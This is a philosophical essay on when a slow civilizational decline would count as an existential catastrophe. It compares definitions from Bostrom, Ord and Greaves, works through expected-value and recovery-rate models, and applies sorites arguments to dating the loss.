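# Locating the point of no return in gradual civilizational decline

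## What the definitions of existential risk require of a slow decline

In the philosophy of long-run risk, an existential catastrophe is either the premature extinction of humanity or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential, meaning roughly how good its future could still be. An existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe. Most writing on the subject concerns sudden events such as nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and asteroid impacts. A gradual decline is a long worsening of capacities, institutions or values, in steps each too small to call a catastrophe. To count as existential, such a decline seems to need a point of no return, a time after which recovery is impossible, or less likely than some stated level, given a stated set of actions people could take.

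Suppose a civilization that spans the Earth loses one percent of its capacities each decade. Its schools teach slightly less than they used to, its courts are slightly slower, its harvests are slightly smaller, and each generation finds this normal. After six hundred years, about 55 percent of its capacities remain. A historian in year 600 wants to know whether the civilization has suffered an existential catastrophe, and if so, when. The catastrophe might have happened centuries earlier, or the civilization might be partway through a setback that its descendants will reverse in another six centuries and barely remember. The schools and harvests of year 600 could look the same in either case.

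### Permanent, drastic, potential

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who gave the term "existential risk" its present meaning, has defined it twice. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) counts as existential any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) covers the premature extinction of such life and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" excludes a civilization that has already made good use of its chances and dies with the universe. *The Precipice* (Ord 2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, defines existential risks more briefly as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

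A decline that leaves people alive has to qualify under the second half of Bostrom's definition, so it must permanently and drastically damage potential, rather than income, comfort or population.

Of the requirements in these definitions, permanence excludes the most cases. The 2002 paper has a category of global but *endurable* risks, from which humanity could eventually recover. It includes a world war with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade, and worldwide "dark ages", provided that they pass. Ord likewise excludes "new dark ages". Bostrom's 2013 paper calls harm to numerous generations "trans-generational" and requires an existential risk to be "pan-generational", affecting all or almost all future generations. Six hundred years of decline would affect about twenty-four generations, which is too few to qualify unless the decline also determines what happens to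 everyone afterwards.

The bar is so high because even a long setback takes up very little of humanity's possible future. Bostrom, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and could sustainably support a billion people, which leaves room for at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Six centuries are less than a millionth of that time. Even if every life in those centuries were worth nothing, a full recovery afterwards would limit the loss to less than a millionth of the future's possible value. Without a recovery, most of the value of the remaining billion years would be lost. As simplifications, Bostrom assumes that the value of lives adds up and that it doesn't matter when people live. Someone who gives less weight to distant generations will see a much smaller difference between a long setback and a permanent one.

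Bostrom's and Ord's definitions do not require that recovery be strictly impossible. Bostrom calls a flaw in humanity's future irremediable if it "cannot feasibly be subsequently put right", which is weaker than "can never". Ord's fuller statement, which Michael Aird quotes in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* (published by the research group Convergence Analysis), is weaker still, since it includes collapses after which "some remote chance of recovery" remains. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, objected that requiring strict permanence excludes a civilization that lies crippled for millions or even billions of years and then recovers. Bostrom can accept excluding a delay of millions of years. A million years is 0.1% of a billion, and his 2013 paper describes a delay of several million years as "brief" in this context. A delay of billions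 of years is harder to dismiss, because Earth may no longer be habitable by then.

"Drastic" is deliberately vague. Ord leaves the threshold open, requiring only that the greater part of the potential be gone and very little remain. Aird would write "the vast majority" into the definition. He classes smaller lasting losses as "non-existential trajectory changes", but warns that non-existential does not mean unimportant. A civilization that permanently lost a third of its potential would therefore not have suffered an existential catastrophe. The civilization in the example has lost 45 percent of its *capacities* by year 600, but this does not establish a drastic loss of potential, because a society half as capable as its ancestors can still have all their prospects.

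Ord deliberately does not say how the set of possible futures determines humanity's "potential". Torres doubts that any facts could settle the matter, since an anarcho-primitivist could see the same decline as bringing humanity closer to its potential. The term has rival readings, and the choice among them affects when that potential counts as lost.

### Where a slow decline fits in Bostrom's classes

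In 2002 Bostrom sorted existential risks into bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (humanity survives but can never reach a "posthuman" stage of development), shrieks (humanity reaches that stage, but in a form that realizes very little of what was desirable) and whimpers. In a whimper, the only category that is slow by definition, a posthuman civilization arises and then evolves "gradually but irrevocably" towards a state in which the things people value have disappeared, or nearly so. The declining civilization in the example never became posthuman, so it would be a crunch despite its slowness. Bostrom thought crunches much less probable than bangs and advised against letting them dominate anyone's thinking, but he thought they would deserve a closer look if technological and economic development slowed substantially.

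The 2013 paper replaces these classes with new ones built around *technological maturity*, the stage at which a civilization's productivity and control over nature come close to the feasible maximum. Besides extinction there are three:

- **Permanent stagnation.** Humanity survives and never reaches maturity. It may collapse and not recover, level off on a plateau, or go through collapse and recovery over and over.
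- **Flawed realization.** Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Either it never puts its technology to good use, or it does so at first, in a setup that is bound to degenerate (Bostrom calls this *ephemeral realization*).
- **Subsequent ruination.** Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later developments ruin them permanently.

The example belongs under permanent stagnation, if it belongs anywhere. But the other two classes show that the date of a catastrophe can depend on the cause of the decline. Suppose two mature civilizations each flourish for a thousand years and then slowly decay. In the first, the decay was built in from the start, perhaps because humanity had split into rival factions that nothing could reunite. This is ephemeral realization, and the catastrophe dates from the founding. The second was sound until something went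 wrong in its second millennium. This is subsequent ruination, and the catastrophe dates from a thousand years later, even if the two recorded histories match year for year.

Bostrom also places the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a permanent collapse. One might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse of global civilization, so anyone who proposes otherwise must give "an account of why recovery would not occur". A claim of permanent decline needs the same account, and perhaps a stronger one, since a slow decline leaves most of the people, tools and libraries in place for a long time. Bostrom also argues that the longer the period under consideration, the more likely it is that something breaks a pattern of plateau or repeated collapse, leading either upwards to maturity or downwards to unrecovered collapse and perhaps extinction. A decline of one percent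 a decade can't go on indefinitely either, since less than one percent would be left after five thousand years. It has to reverse, level out or end in extinction, and the slope of the first few centuries doesn't determine which.

### The same decline under other definitions

Not everyone who writes about existential risk uses the wide definition. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review article, gives Bostrom's definition but then, for its own purposes, treats existential risk and extinction risk as interchangeable. Torres reported in 2015 that the extinction-only sense was more common. In ordinary speech, "the end of the world" usually means the collapse of civilization, according to *Existential catastrophe*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The entry counts a collapse as an existential catastrophe only if it is both global and irreversible.

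Applied to the example, these usages give dates that differ by centuries. Suppose that in year 150 the civilization uses up something that nobody can ever rebuild without. In year 400 the last states stop functioning, and a few million people live on as foragers. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave such survival as an example of lost potential without extinction.

Under a definition that counts only extinction, a decline is not an existential catastrophe as long as anyone is alive. This holds however deep the decline goes, even though it causes a great deal of misery.

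If the definition is based on collapse, the catastrophe occurs in year 400, when the institutions fail. Most historians would probably pick this date because it is the one with visible damage.

On a definition based on potential, the point of no return falls in year 150, when the civilization still has about 86 percent of its original capacities and complaints about its schools would sound ordinary.

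If the irreplaceable thing instead lasts until year 900, the collapse still comes in year 400, but for the next five centuries the foragers could in principle recover. On the potential-based definition, the catastrophe comes only when that possibility ends. The loss of potential can therefore come long before the visible damage or long after it. Studying the damage more closely won't show which, because the answer depends on when recovery becomes impossible.

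### Present conditions and future prospects

A civilization's prospects are usually quantified as *expected value*, the average value of its possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a civilization has only two possible futures, a great one worth 100 and a poor one worth 1, and an 80 percent chance of the great one. The expected value of its future is 80.2. If an event cuts that chance to 5 percent, the expected value drops to just under 6, and this can happen without any immediate change in daily life.

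Such a drop often happens through *lock-in*, which makes a state of affairs very hard or impossible to reverse. Ord describes the loss of potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". The state doesn't have to be bad by present standards. In Ord's view, if humanity's potential greatly exceeds what it has achieved so far, anything that locked in the current state would be an existential catastrophe. His example is an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress. He compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child feels no immediate suffering, but the choice may have locked in a catastrophic outcome for the rest of its life. *Existential Risks FAQ* (Bostrom 2013) uses the comparison of a lifetime prison sentence. The prisoner may be in good health when such a sentence begins.

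Conditions can also worsen while humanity's long-term prospects remain intact. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He holds that the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. A slow decline is unlikely to worsen life as much and as quickly as the first war would. However, Parfit's comparison works only if the surviving one percent eventually rebuild. If they never do, the two wars are much closer in severity, because both destroy nearly all of humanity's potential.

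The FAQ also states without qualification that no existential catastrophe has ever occurred. If the definition were about extinction, humanity's survival would be enough to confirm this. Under a definition based on potential, the claim is a judgement about how good the future can still be, which the historical record alone can't establish.

### Slow cases in Bostrom, Ord and Aird

Bostrom worked out one slow case in an appendix on what he called an evolutionary whimper. If minds ran on computers and could copy themselves almost instantly, evolution would go much faster than it does now. The activities that people value might not be the productive ones, in which case people who spent resources on them, whom Bostrom called "hobbyists", would lose ground to competitors who didn't. If property rights were nearly perfect, the hobbyists' share of total resources would only shrink. Otherwise they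 would probably die out. A society could protect them, for instance by taxing everyone else, but it would then fall behind societies that refused to, so the protection might work only under a single authority at the highest level.

This process could take a very long time, but Bostrom thought it mattered for policy early on because near-term choices may decide whether it begins, and once it is running it could be difficult or impossible to halt. The hobbyists could still be thriving when the last chance to save them passed. Bostrom offered this reasoning as a "suggestive narrative" and said it was not a rigorous proof, so it is weak evidence that such a decline will happen. It does show that a slow catastrophe with an early point of no return is a coherent idea.

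Ord applies that idea to climate change, in passages that Convergence Analysis reproduces. His central worry there is that present actions might all but lock in a disaster that arrives much later. The time of the existential catastrophe could then be *now*, when the potential is lost. Ord's probability estimates for the next hundred years work the same way. When the effects are delayed, the estimate is the probability of reaching the point of no return within the century, whenever the suffering comes.

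Aird argues that, under the definitions of existential catastrophe, humanity could lose its potential slowly or without anyone noticing, although discussions tend to feature events with a clear beginning and end that people would notice at the time. Ord's examples include worlds that never recognize some serious form of injustice, and their inhabitants would presumably say that things were fine. Aird also cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who describes a failure to align AI systems with human interests in which people may never agree that things have gone wrong.

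This seems right as a reading of the definitions. But "without anyone noticing" and "slowly" are different claims, and the second fits poorly with Ord's way of dating. An unnoticed catastrophe can still have a date, as the uneducated child shows. If the potential is lost a little at a time, it is less obvious that any one year is the year of the catastrophe. The sorites argument, in which removing a single grain never turns a heap into something that isn't a heap, is a reason to suspect that there is no such year.

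## Choosing a measure of lost potential and of permanence

We can date a loss only if some quantity falls. The choice of quantity hardly matters for a sudden extinction, because every plausible measure of humanity's potential drops to zero on the same day. In a slow decline, these measures can fall centuries apart, and some may not fall at all.

### Three readings of potential

The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers three readings of the word.

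The simplest measure of potential is the value of the best future that is still possible. This value can fall but never rise, because an impossible future doesn't become possible later. Someone who skips a party, for example, may permanently lose the chance of a life with the partner they would have met there. On this measure, a slow decline would have a precise point of no return, the moment when the last good future becomes impossible. Greaves doubts that such a moment ever comes. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity exactly, so the best possible future would be as good as before. One could reply that only "live" possibilities count, but a possibility is presumably live only if its probability isn't negligible, so the measure would then depend on probability.

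Her other objection uses a case that doesn't depend on quantum physics, which she calls *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but people have about a 1 percent chance of overthrowing it. Suppose that a free future is worth 100 and a future under the regime is worth 0. The best possible future is still worth 100, so on this reading the takeover has not reduced humanity's potential. Greaves thinks a definition has to count the takeover as an existential catastrophe, and the concept seems to have little point otherwise.

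If potential means expected value, this case gives the result Greaves wants. Assuming that freedom was certain beforehand, the takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 1. Greaves accepts this reading and objects only to the word "potential", which she would leave out of the official definition because she finds "expected value" less confusing.

The remaining candidate, which Ord considers in a note to *The Precipice*, is expected value assuming that humanity follows the best course of action open to it. This is closer to ordinary usage, in which a student's potential is what they could do rather than what they will probably do. Greaves objects that this measure excludes the cases people worry about, such as a locked-in dictatorship. People fear such a dictatorship because they don't expect humanity to act for the best under it. The measure assumes that humanity will, so it does not count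 the dictatorship as a loss of potential.

For a slow decline, this last reading deserves more consideration than Greaves gives it. Imagine a shrinking civilization that still has the libraries, ores and skilled people it needs. It would have a 90 percent chance of recovering if it used them well, but its factions refuse to cooperate, so its actual chance is 5 percent. Greaves seems right that we should use the 5 percent figure to judge how bad the situation is. But a point of no return is relative to a set of actions, and a person who wants to know whether anything can still be done needs the 90 percent figure. The word "humanity" is a problem, though, because under a dictatorship the best course for humanity includes the dictators' resignation, which nobody outside the regime can bring about. So the measure is informative only together with a list of who can act and what they can do.

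### A regime with a slight chance of escape

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) arrived at expected value as a measure of lost potential eight years before Greaves, using two similar regimes as examples in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. The first regime controls the Earth through mass surveillance, with no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and nobody survives. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord want to date it to the start of the regime, because after that it was only a matter of time until something wiped out humanity. Bostrom's definition gives this earlier date.

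Humanity has a slight chance of escaping the second regime, and they find Bostrom's definition unclear on whether this case is an existential catastrophe. Denying that it is one seems wrong, since people have the same reasons to avoid it as an existential catastrophe. But calling it one would be odd if humanity later escapes and recovers, because then the loss wasn't permanent. They trace the difficulty to treating potential as something a civilization either has or lacks, and propose instead to define an existential catastrophe as any event that destroys a large share of expected value.

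Cotton-Barratt and Ord then suppose that humanity falls under the second regime and later loses its remaining hope of escape. On their definition, these are two existential catastrophes, because each event destroys most of the expected value that existed just before it. In the numbers used above, the takeover reduces expected value from 100 to 1, and the loss of any hope of escape reduces it from 1 to 0. If people escape instead, expected value goes back up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an *existential eucatastrophe*, borrowing Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. The takeover still counts as an existential catastrophe even if people later escape.

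### Dating a loss by interval or from a baseline

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define a catastrophe as an event, and a slow decline may not contain a suitable one. Greaves discusses a version of the expected-value definition that needs only a stretch of time. An existential catastrophe occurs between an earlier time t1 and a later time t2 if

E[V, p<sub>t1</sub>] − E[V, p<sub>t2</sub>] > α (E[V, p<sub>t1</sub>] − E[V, p<sub>t1</sub><sup>X</sup>])

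Here V is the value of the world's whole history, p<sub>t</sub> is the set of objective chances at time t, and E[V, p<sub>t</sub>] is the expected value given those chances. X stands for the immediate but painless extinction of humanity, so the bracket on the right is what humanity's future is worth at t1. The fraction α has to be large, and Greaves suggests 90 percent but allows that 50 percent would also be reasonable. Because V covers the past as well as the future, the end of a good century isn't a loss, since the century's value still counts toward V. So a civilization near the end of a billion good years has suffered no catastrophe, even though it has little future left.

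Suppose that expected value starts at 100, that extinction would leave 0, and that each year removes 1 percent of what remains. Half is gone after 69 years and 90 percent after 230, but any single century removes only 63 percent of the value at its start. With α at 90 percent, an existential catastrophe therefore occurs between year 0 and year 230, although none occurs within any single year, decade or century of that period.

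This fits a slow decline rather well, but it produces too many dates. The period from year 0 to year 230 qualifies, as does the period from year 1 to year 231, and so on for as long as the decline continues. A 460-year decline therefore contains either two catastrophes end to end or 231 overlapping ones, and the formula gives no basis for choosing between these counts.

Fixing the baseline gives a single date. If the baseline is year 0, 90 percent of the value at that time is gone by year 230, and there can be no second catastrophe because only a tenth of the original value is left to lose. But the date depends on the baseline, so a historian who starts from year 50 will arrive at year 280.

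With a fixed baseline, there are also no longer two catastrophes. Measured from before the takeover, closing the escape route loses only 1 out of an original 100. That is the same loss as in the first year of the 1 percent decline, which hardly anyone would call an existential catastrophe. The choice of measure probably has to depend on its purpose. People living under the regime must decide how hard to protect their last hope, so they care about the share of what remains. A historian who wants to know when the civilization lost the prospects it once had needs a fixed baseline and a reason for choosing its year.

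Smaller disasters suggest one possible reason to set the baseline for a decline just before whatever started it, such as a law, an invasion or the exhaustion of a mine. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson compares an Austrian train accident that killed 155 people, which the regional governor called a catastrophe, with the 552 deaths on Austrian roads in a single year, which few would call one. On one of the definitions he examines, whether many small losses make up one catastrophe depends on whether they form one outcome. It is natural to add up 155 extra road deaths if a higher speed limit caused them, but not if they merely happened in the same year. By analogy, this choice of baseline works only if the losses in a decline have a common cause. The legal scholar Richard Posner's definition, which Stefánsson also discusses, would exclude most slow declines because it requires a harm so sudden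 that it seems discontinuous with what came before.

In the 1 percent example, expected value can fall steadily only if each year might have gone better. An expected value already includes every possible future, weighted by its probability, so if the decline had been certain in year 0, the figure for year 0 would have included the whole loss and wouldn't have fallen afterwards. Suppose that every year there is a 1 percent chance of a reform that would roughly double the civilization's expected value, from 100 to 199 in the first year, and that every year the reform fails to come. Expected value then drops by exactly 1 percent a year. The chance of 230 such failures in a row is about 10 percent. On this measure, a loss is gradual only if it comes from missing such chances over many years. A decline that was certain from the start counts as a sudden loss at the start, as in Bostrom's ephemeral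 realization.

### The time of the loss and the time of its discovery

People living through a decline may not know how likely it is to be permanent. Greaves uses a case called *Secret lock-in* to separate the loss of potential from knowledge of that loss. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, and only its inner core knows this. Everyone else may find out years later.

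It seems natural to say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover and that the discovery only revealed it, but a definition can easily imply otherwise. Suppose the public's evidence supported a 50 percent chance of overthrowing the regime, and we measure a catastrophe by how far expected value falls when we take some event as given. Given the discovery, the chance drops to almost zero, so the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks this result is tolerable because it wouldn't lead anyone to spend resources badly, but she would rather avoid it.

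One remedy is to ask how things would go if the discovery came about, rather than what people should believe on learning of it. This is called *counterfactual imaging*, and Greaves builds it into her preferred definition. Finding out that a regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent, so the discovery doesn't worsen the prospects. Another remedy is the interval definition, which uses objective chances. The chance of overthrow was close to zero from the takeover onwards, whatever the resistance had reason to think, and the discovery didn't lower it.

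The same holds for the slow case in which a civilization uses up something irreplaceable in year 150 but a survey reveals this only in year 300. Measuring potential by objective chances still puts the loss in year 150. If we instead use what people had reason to believe, their confidence is misplaced for 150 years, and their prospects then appear to collapse in the year of the survey.

Objective chances have a difficulty of their own, which is why Greaves doesn't make the interval definition her first choice. They can't be the chances of fundamental physics, because if physics is deterministic, the actual future has always had a probability of 1 and no potential has ever been lost. She has in mind everyday chances, like the one-in-two chance of a fair coin landing heads, or the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, which President Kennedy put at between one in three and even.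 But these chances depend on the level of description. If salt is building up in the soil of an irrigated plain, the chance of recovery might be 60 percent when the plain is described by its harvest records and 2 percent when it is described by its soil chemistry on the same day. Greaves allows that there may be no privileged level, in which case whether a catastrophe has happened depends on the description. In a decline, the date of the catastrophe would depend on it too.

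The choice of evidence creates a different problem in hindsight. A historian in year 600 already knows about the loss in year 150, so taking it as given doesn't change their expectations, and the loss seems not to have been a catastrophe. Greaves's most direct answer is to make the verdict relative to a time and use evidence from before the event. This is workable, but the historian must then reconstruct what people in year 149 had reason to believe.

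### Permanence as a race

The definition Greaves finally prefers requires the loss of expected value to be *permanent*. She wants to exclude cases like a deliberately unrealistic one in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people in the twenty-first century, all in unrelieved torment, and everything returns to normal after 2200. The drop in expected value could be as large as if humanity had died out, but the future after 2200 is intact. A loss measured only from the 2020s would always count as permanent, because the past doesn't change, so excluding such cases requires testing at every later date whether most of the value of the future *from then on* is missing.

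Cotton-Barratt and Ord's 2015 definition of existential catastrophe does not require permanence. *The Precipice* allows a remote chance of recovery, but in Ord's later essay *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, existential catastrophes "rule out the chance of a subsequent recovery". In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that the standard definitions never specify how likely permanence has to be. A simple model at least shows what this likelihood depends on.

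Suppose that in each century a declined civilization has a chance r of recovering its former prospects and a chance e of going extinct. If neither happens, it enters the next century in the same position. Call its overall chance of recovering first P. It either recovers in the present century, with probability r, or gets through the century unchanged, with probability 1 − r − e, and then has the same chance P as before. So P = r + (1 − r − e)P, which simplifies to

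P = r / (r + e)

With the extinction rate at 1 percent a century, the results are as follows.

| Recovery rate per century | Chance of recovering before extinction | Average time until one or the other |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | about 900 years |
| 1% | 50% | 5,000 years |
| 0.1% | 9% | about 9,100 years |

The chance of recovery depends only on the ratio of the recovery rate to the extinction rate. A civilization that recovers very slowly can still be likely to recover if its risk of extinction is even lower. In the bottom row, cutting the extinction rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises the chance of recovery from 9 to 50 percent, with the recovery rate unchanged. So a civilization that can't find a way to make recovery easier may still greatly improve its prospects by reducing its risk of extinction.

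If there is no risk of extinction, any constant recovery rate above zero eventually brings recovery. At 0.1 percent a century, the chance of having recovered reaches 50 percent after about 69,000 years. That is a very long time for the people involved, but less than a ten-thousandth of the billion years Bostrom considers. A low recovery rate is therefore not enough to make the loss permanent. Either something, such as extinction, has to end the chance of recovery, or the rate has to keep falling.

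The recovery rate also has to fall fast enough to leave a chance of never recovering. If it starts at 10 percent a century and shrinks smoothly, halving every hundred years, its sum over all future time is 0.1/ln 2, or about 0.144. The chance of never recovering is then e<sup>−0.144</sup> (here e is the mathematical constant, not the extinction rate), or about 87 percent. If the rate instead drops in steps, with a full 10 percent chance of recovery in the first century, 5 percent in the second and so on, the chance of never recovering is 81 percent. But if the chance of recovery is 10 percent in the first century, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit. Recovery is then certain eventually, though it takes roughly 50,000 years to reach an even chance. Which pattern applies depends on what drives the rate down, whether lost resources or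 entrenched institutions.

The model also gives a date for the point of no return, once someone chooses a threshold for the chance of recovery. With the smoothly halving rate, the chance of ever recovering is 13 percent at the outset. It falls below 10 percent after about 45 years and below 1 percent after about 384 years. With constant rates, the chance is the same in every century, so waiting does not bring a point of no return closer. If there was one, it came when the rates took their present values.

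### Maturity as the yardstick

The discussion so far has taken the value of each future as given. The sharpest dispute about measuring potential is over that value, especially the value of technological maturity, the near-maximum of productivity and control over nature on which Bostrom based his 2013 classes. Torres's Current Affairs article *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021) lists what "our potential" means on this view: subjugating nature, maximizing productivity, replacing humanity with a posthuman species, colonizing the universe and filling it with simulated people. Torres denies that everyone is bound to serve this goal, and thinks it leads people to dismiss disasters that humanity would survive, such as climate change.

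Commenters in *Is existential risk a useless category?* debate Torres's test case, a world where progress continues for one more decade. Medicine cures Alzheimer's disease, diabetes and heart disease, life expectancy reaches 95, and the population settles at about 8 billion. Then technology stops advancing for good, and people live in these conditions for a billion years, until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. Under Bostrom's classification, this is permanent stagnation and therefore an existential catastrophe. Yet this world contains about 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> lives, which is about eight times the minimum Bostrom derived for a habitable Earth, but about one part in 10<sup>41</sup> of the 10<sup>58</sup> simulated lives that Current Affairs attributes to a later estimate of his.

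Cremer and Kemp make the same point with the example of a sustainable and equitable society that lasts a billion years without major technological progress. They think few people would put it in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone. They cite a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers identified as consequentialists, of whom total utilitarians are only a part. They concede that an unrepresentative view may be correct, but they worry about relying on one such view alone when people disagree so much. Their wording goes further than Bostrom's definition here, because the stable society can share a category with nuclear extinction without being equally bad. But if one adds up lives as Bostrom does and expects space settlement, the difference between the two outcomes is tiny compared with the number of lives missing from both.

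*Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism* accepts many of the criticisms of Bostrom but holds that newer formulations, above all Ord's, escape them. *Remarks about longtermism* argues that Torres mistakes one brand of technological utopianism for longtermism as a whole, though early longtermists may have overemphasized that brand. The expected-value definition seems to support these defenses. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" to mean "whatever it is we care about and want in the world". Someone who wants a stable, equal society can use that as the measure of value, in which case the society in the example has lost nothing.

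Expected value also compares an outcome with what was likely, not with the best that could have happened. Suppose the stable society is worth 10 and a mature civilization 1,000. If maturity had an even chance before progress stopped, expected value falls from 505 to 10, a loss of 98 percent. With only a 1 percent chance, it falls from 19.9 to 10, a loss of about half, which is too small to count as a catastrophe if α is 90 percent. Someone who holds the high yardstick can therefore still deny that the stable society is a catastrophe if maturity was never likely.

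Cremer and Kemp are not satisfied with neutral wording. They point out that *The Precipice* leaves potential undefined and then devotes much of its last chapter to transhumanist expansion into space. They also find Ord's order of steps puzzling, because humanity is supposed to make itself safe from existential risk before holding a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is, but it can't tell which risks threaten that potential without some idea of the answer. Both sides have a point, since the formula is neutral but using it to date the point of no return requires value judgments that are not neutral.

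The formula doesn't work at all on some views of why extinction is bad. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, defends an *equivalence view*, on which extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, and not because of the future lives it prevents. On such a view, the immediate, painless extinction in Greaves's formula would be no worse than the loss of the remaining years of those now alive. The threshold for a catastrophe would then be very low, and an ordinary run of terrible decades might meet it. Greaves's definitions assume that premature extinction is enormously bad, and she says that anyone who denies this will need a different benchmark.

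Even writers who think the best futures are vastly better than the present disagree about how important it is to avoid catastrophe. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, stresses that a future without catastrophe could still fall far short of what is possible, and Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other interventions rival reducing existential risk in expected value.

Whether a declining civilization has a point of no return can depend on the measure of lost potential. Suppose its decline levels off at half its former capacities, leaving a society that is peaceful, fair and able to last. Measured against technological maturity, the point of no return is the year in which maturity became unreachable. But if the measure is what Cremer and Kemp's stable society offers, there was no such point, only a transition that some people disliked. Cremer and Kemp suggest specifying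 the dystopias that most theories of value would reject, as an easier first step than agreeing on humanity's potential. If a decline ends in one of those dystopias, people who use different measures can at least look for the same date.

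## Whether a gradual loss has a threshold at all

Historians usually credit the sorites argument to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997). The name comes from *soros*, the Greek word for a heap. Applied to a slow decline, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In year 0, the civilization's potential is intact.
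2. If its potential is intact in any given year, it is still intact a year later.
3. Therefore its potential is intact in every later year.

If the civilization's expected value starts at 100 and falls by 1 percent a year, it drops from about 37.0 to 36.6 between years 99 and 100. It would be strange to say that an existential catastrophe happened in that year. Every other pair of neighbouring years is much the same, so the second premise looks safe. But after a thousand years the expected value is about 0.004, and the argument implies that the potential is still intact.

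The second premise is logically equivalent to the claim that if the potential is lost in any given year, it was already lost the year before. If we start from year 1000, when the potential has plainly gone, and go back one year at a time, we must conclude that it was lost in year 0, before the decline began. This is a problem for anyone who uses the premise to show that a slow decline can't be an existential catastrophe. The logician George Boolos noticed a more direct absurdity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* presents using the word "child". Because the premise covers every step from one year to the next, it also implies that if the potential is intact in year 0, it is intact in year 1000, a claim hardly anyone would accept if they heard it before the premise.

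An argument of the same form would also prove that repair never helps. Suppose the civilization spends a second thousand years reversing its decline step by step. Its potential is lost when the repair begins, and no single year of repair changes it from lost to intact. So the potential is still lost at the end, even though the expected value is back at 100. Anyone who takes comfort in the sorites argument during a decline would have to consider reconstruction pointless for the same reason.

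One could also draw the opposite lesson, that the first year of decline is already the catastrophe because there is no good place for a line later on. Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, discusses slippery-slope arguments about abortion that work like this, keeping the step-by-step premise and rejecting the starting point. Asgeirsson objects that the same reasoning would make every action impermissible, not only the one its users have in mind. Applied to decline, it would mean that no civilization has ever had any potential to lose. A respectable slippery-slope argument needs causal evidence, independent of the sorites, that one step makes the next more likely, for instance that closing one school drives away teachers whom the other schools need.

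### A vague word and an abrupt process

Some of the difficulty comes from the definitions, since Ord and Greaves both leave open exactly how much must be lost. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* quotes a passage in which Bostrom and Milan Ćirković also left the broader term "global catastrophic risk" imprecise. They counted a disaster with 10 million deaths but not one with 10,000, and saw no need yet for a precise cut-off in between.

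Whether the civilization itself changes abruptly is a separate question. Suppose a second civilization has an expected value of 60 until year 150, when it uses up an irreplaceable resource and its expected value falls to 2. The table compares this civilization with the steadily declining one under three readings of "drastic".

| Share of expected value that must be gone | Steady decline of 1% a year | Irreplaceable loss in year 150 |
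|---|---|---|
| 50% | year 69 | year 150 |
| 75% | year 138 | year 150 |
| 90% | year 230 | year 150 |

"Drastic" is equally vague in both cases. For the second civilization, the vagueness makes no difference in practice, because any threshold up to 96 percent gives the same year. In the steady decline, a threshold of exactly 90 percent gives an exact date, year 230, but that year is hardly different from year 229. So whether a change is abrupt doesn't depend on how precisely we define "drastic".

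Choosing a number also has a drawback. Asgeirsson reports an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, in which the law requires prosecution "within a reasonable time". If a court hears a long series of otherwise identical defendants, each charged a day later than the one before, it must eventually let one go and try the next, although a single day can't justify the difference. A fixed time limit would be predictable, but Endicott argues that it can also be arbitrary if it doesn't reflect the law's purpose. A 90 percent threshold for existential catastrophe could be criticized for the same reason.

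In *Sorites on What Matters*, Pummer explains why some borderline cases are less troubling than others. Whether some sand is a heap can be just a matter of whether there are enough grains. In a borderline case, "heap" and "not a heap" are then two descriptions of the same sand, and someone who knows the number of grains isn't missing anything. A patient slowly going under anaesthetic seems different, because at each moment there either is or isn't something it is like to be that patient. These are two different states, even if no doctor can tell them apart.

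The dispute over when a loss becomes "drastic" resembles the one over how many grains make a heap. By year 180 of the steady decline, about 84 percent of the expected value has gone, and two historians who know this could still disagree about whether the loss is drastic. They would be describing the same situation differently, whereas if they disagreed about whether anyone could still rebuild the irrigation works, at least one of them would be wrong about the facts.

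Pummer also distinguishes vague boundaries from cases where a small change triggers a large one. Removing the top brick from a building leaves the rest standing, but removing a brick from the middle may bring everything down. Some physical systems have sharp thresholds of the second kind. Whether a declining civilization has one depends on its resources and institutions, so analyzing the word "drastic" can't settle the question.

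### What theories of vagueness imply for the date

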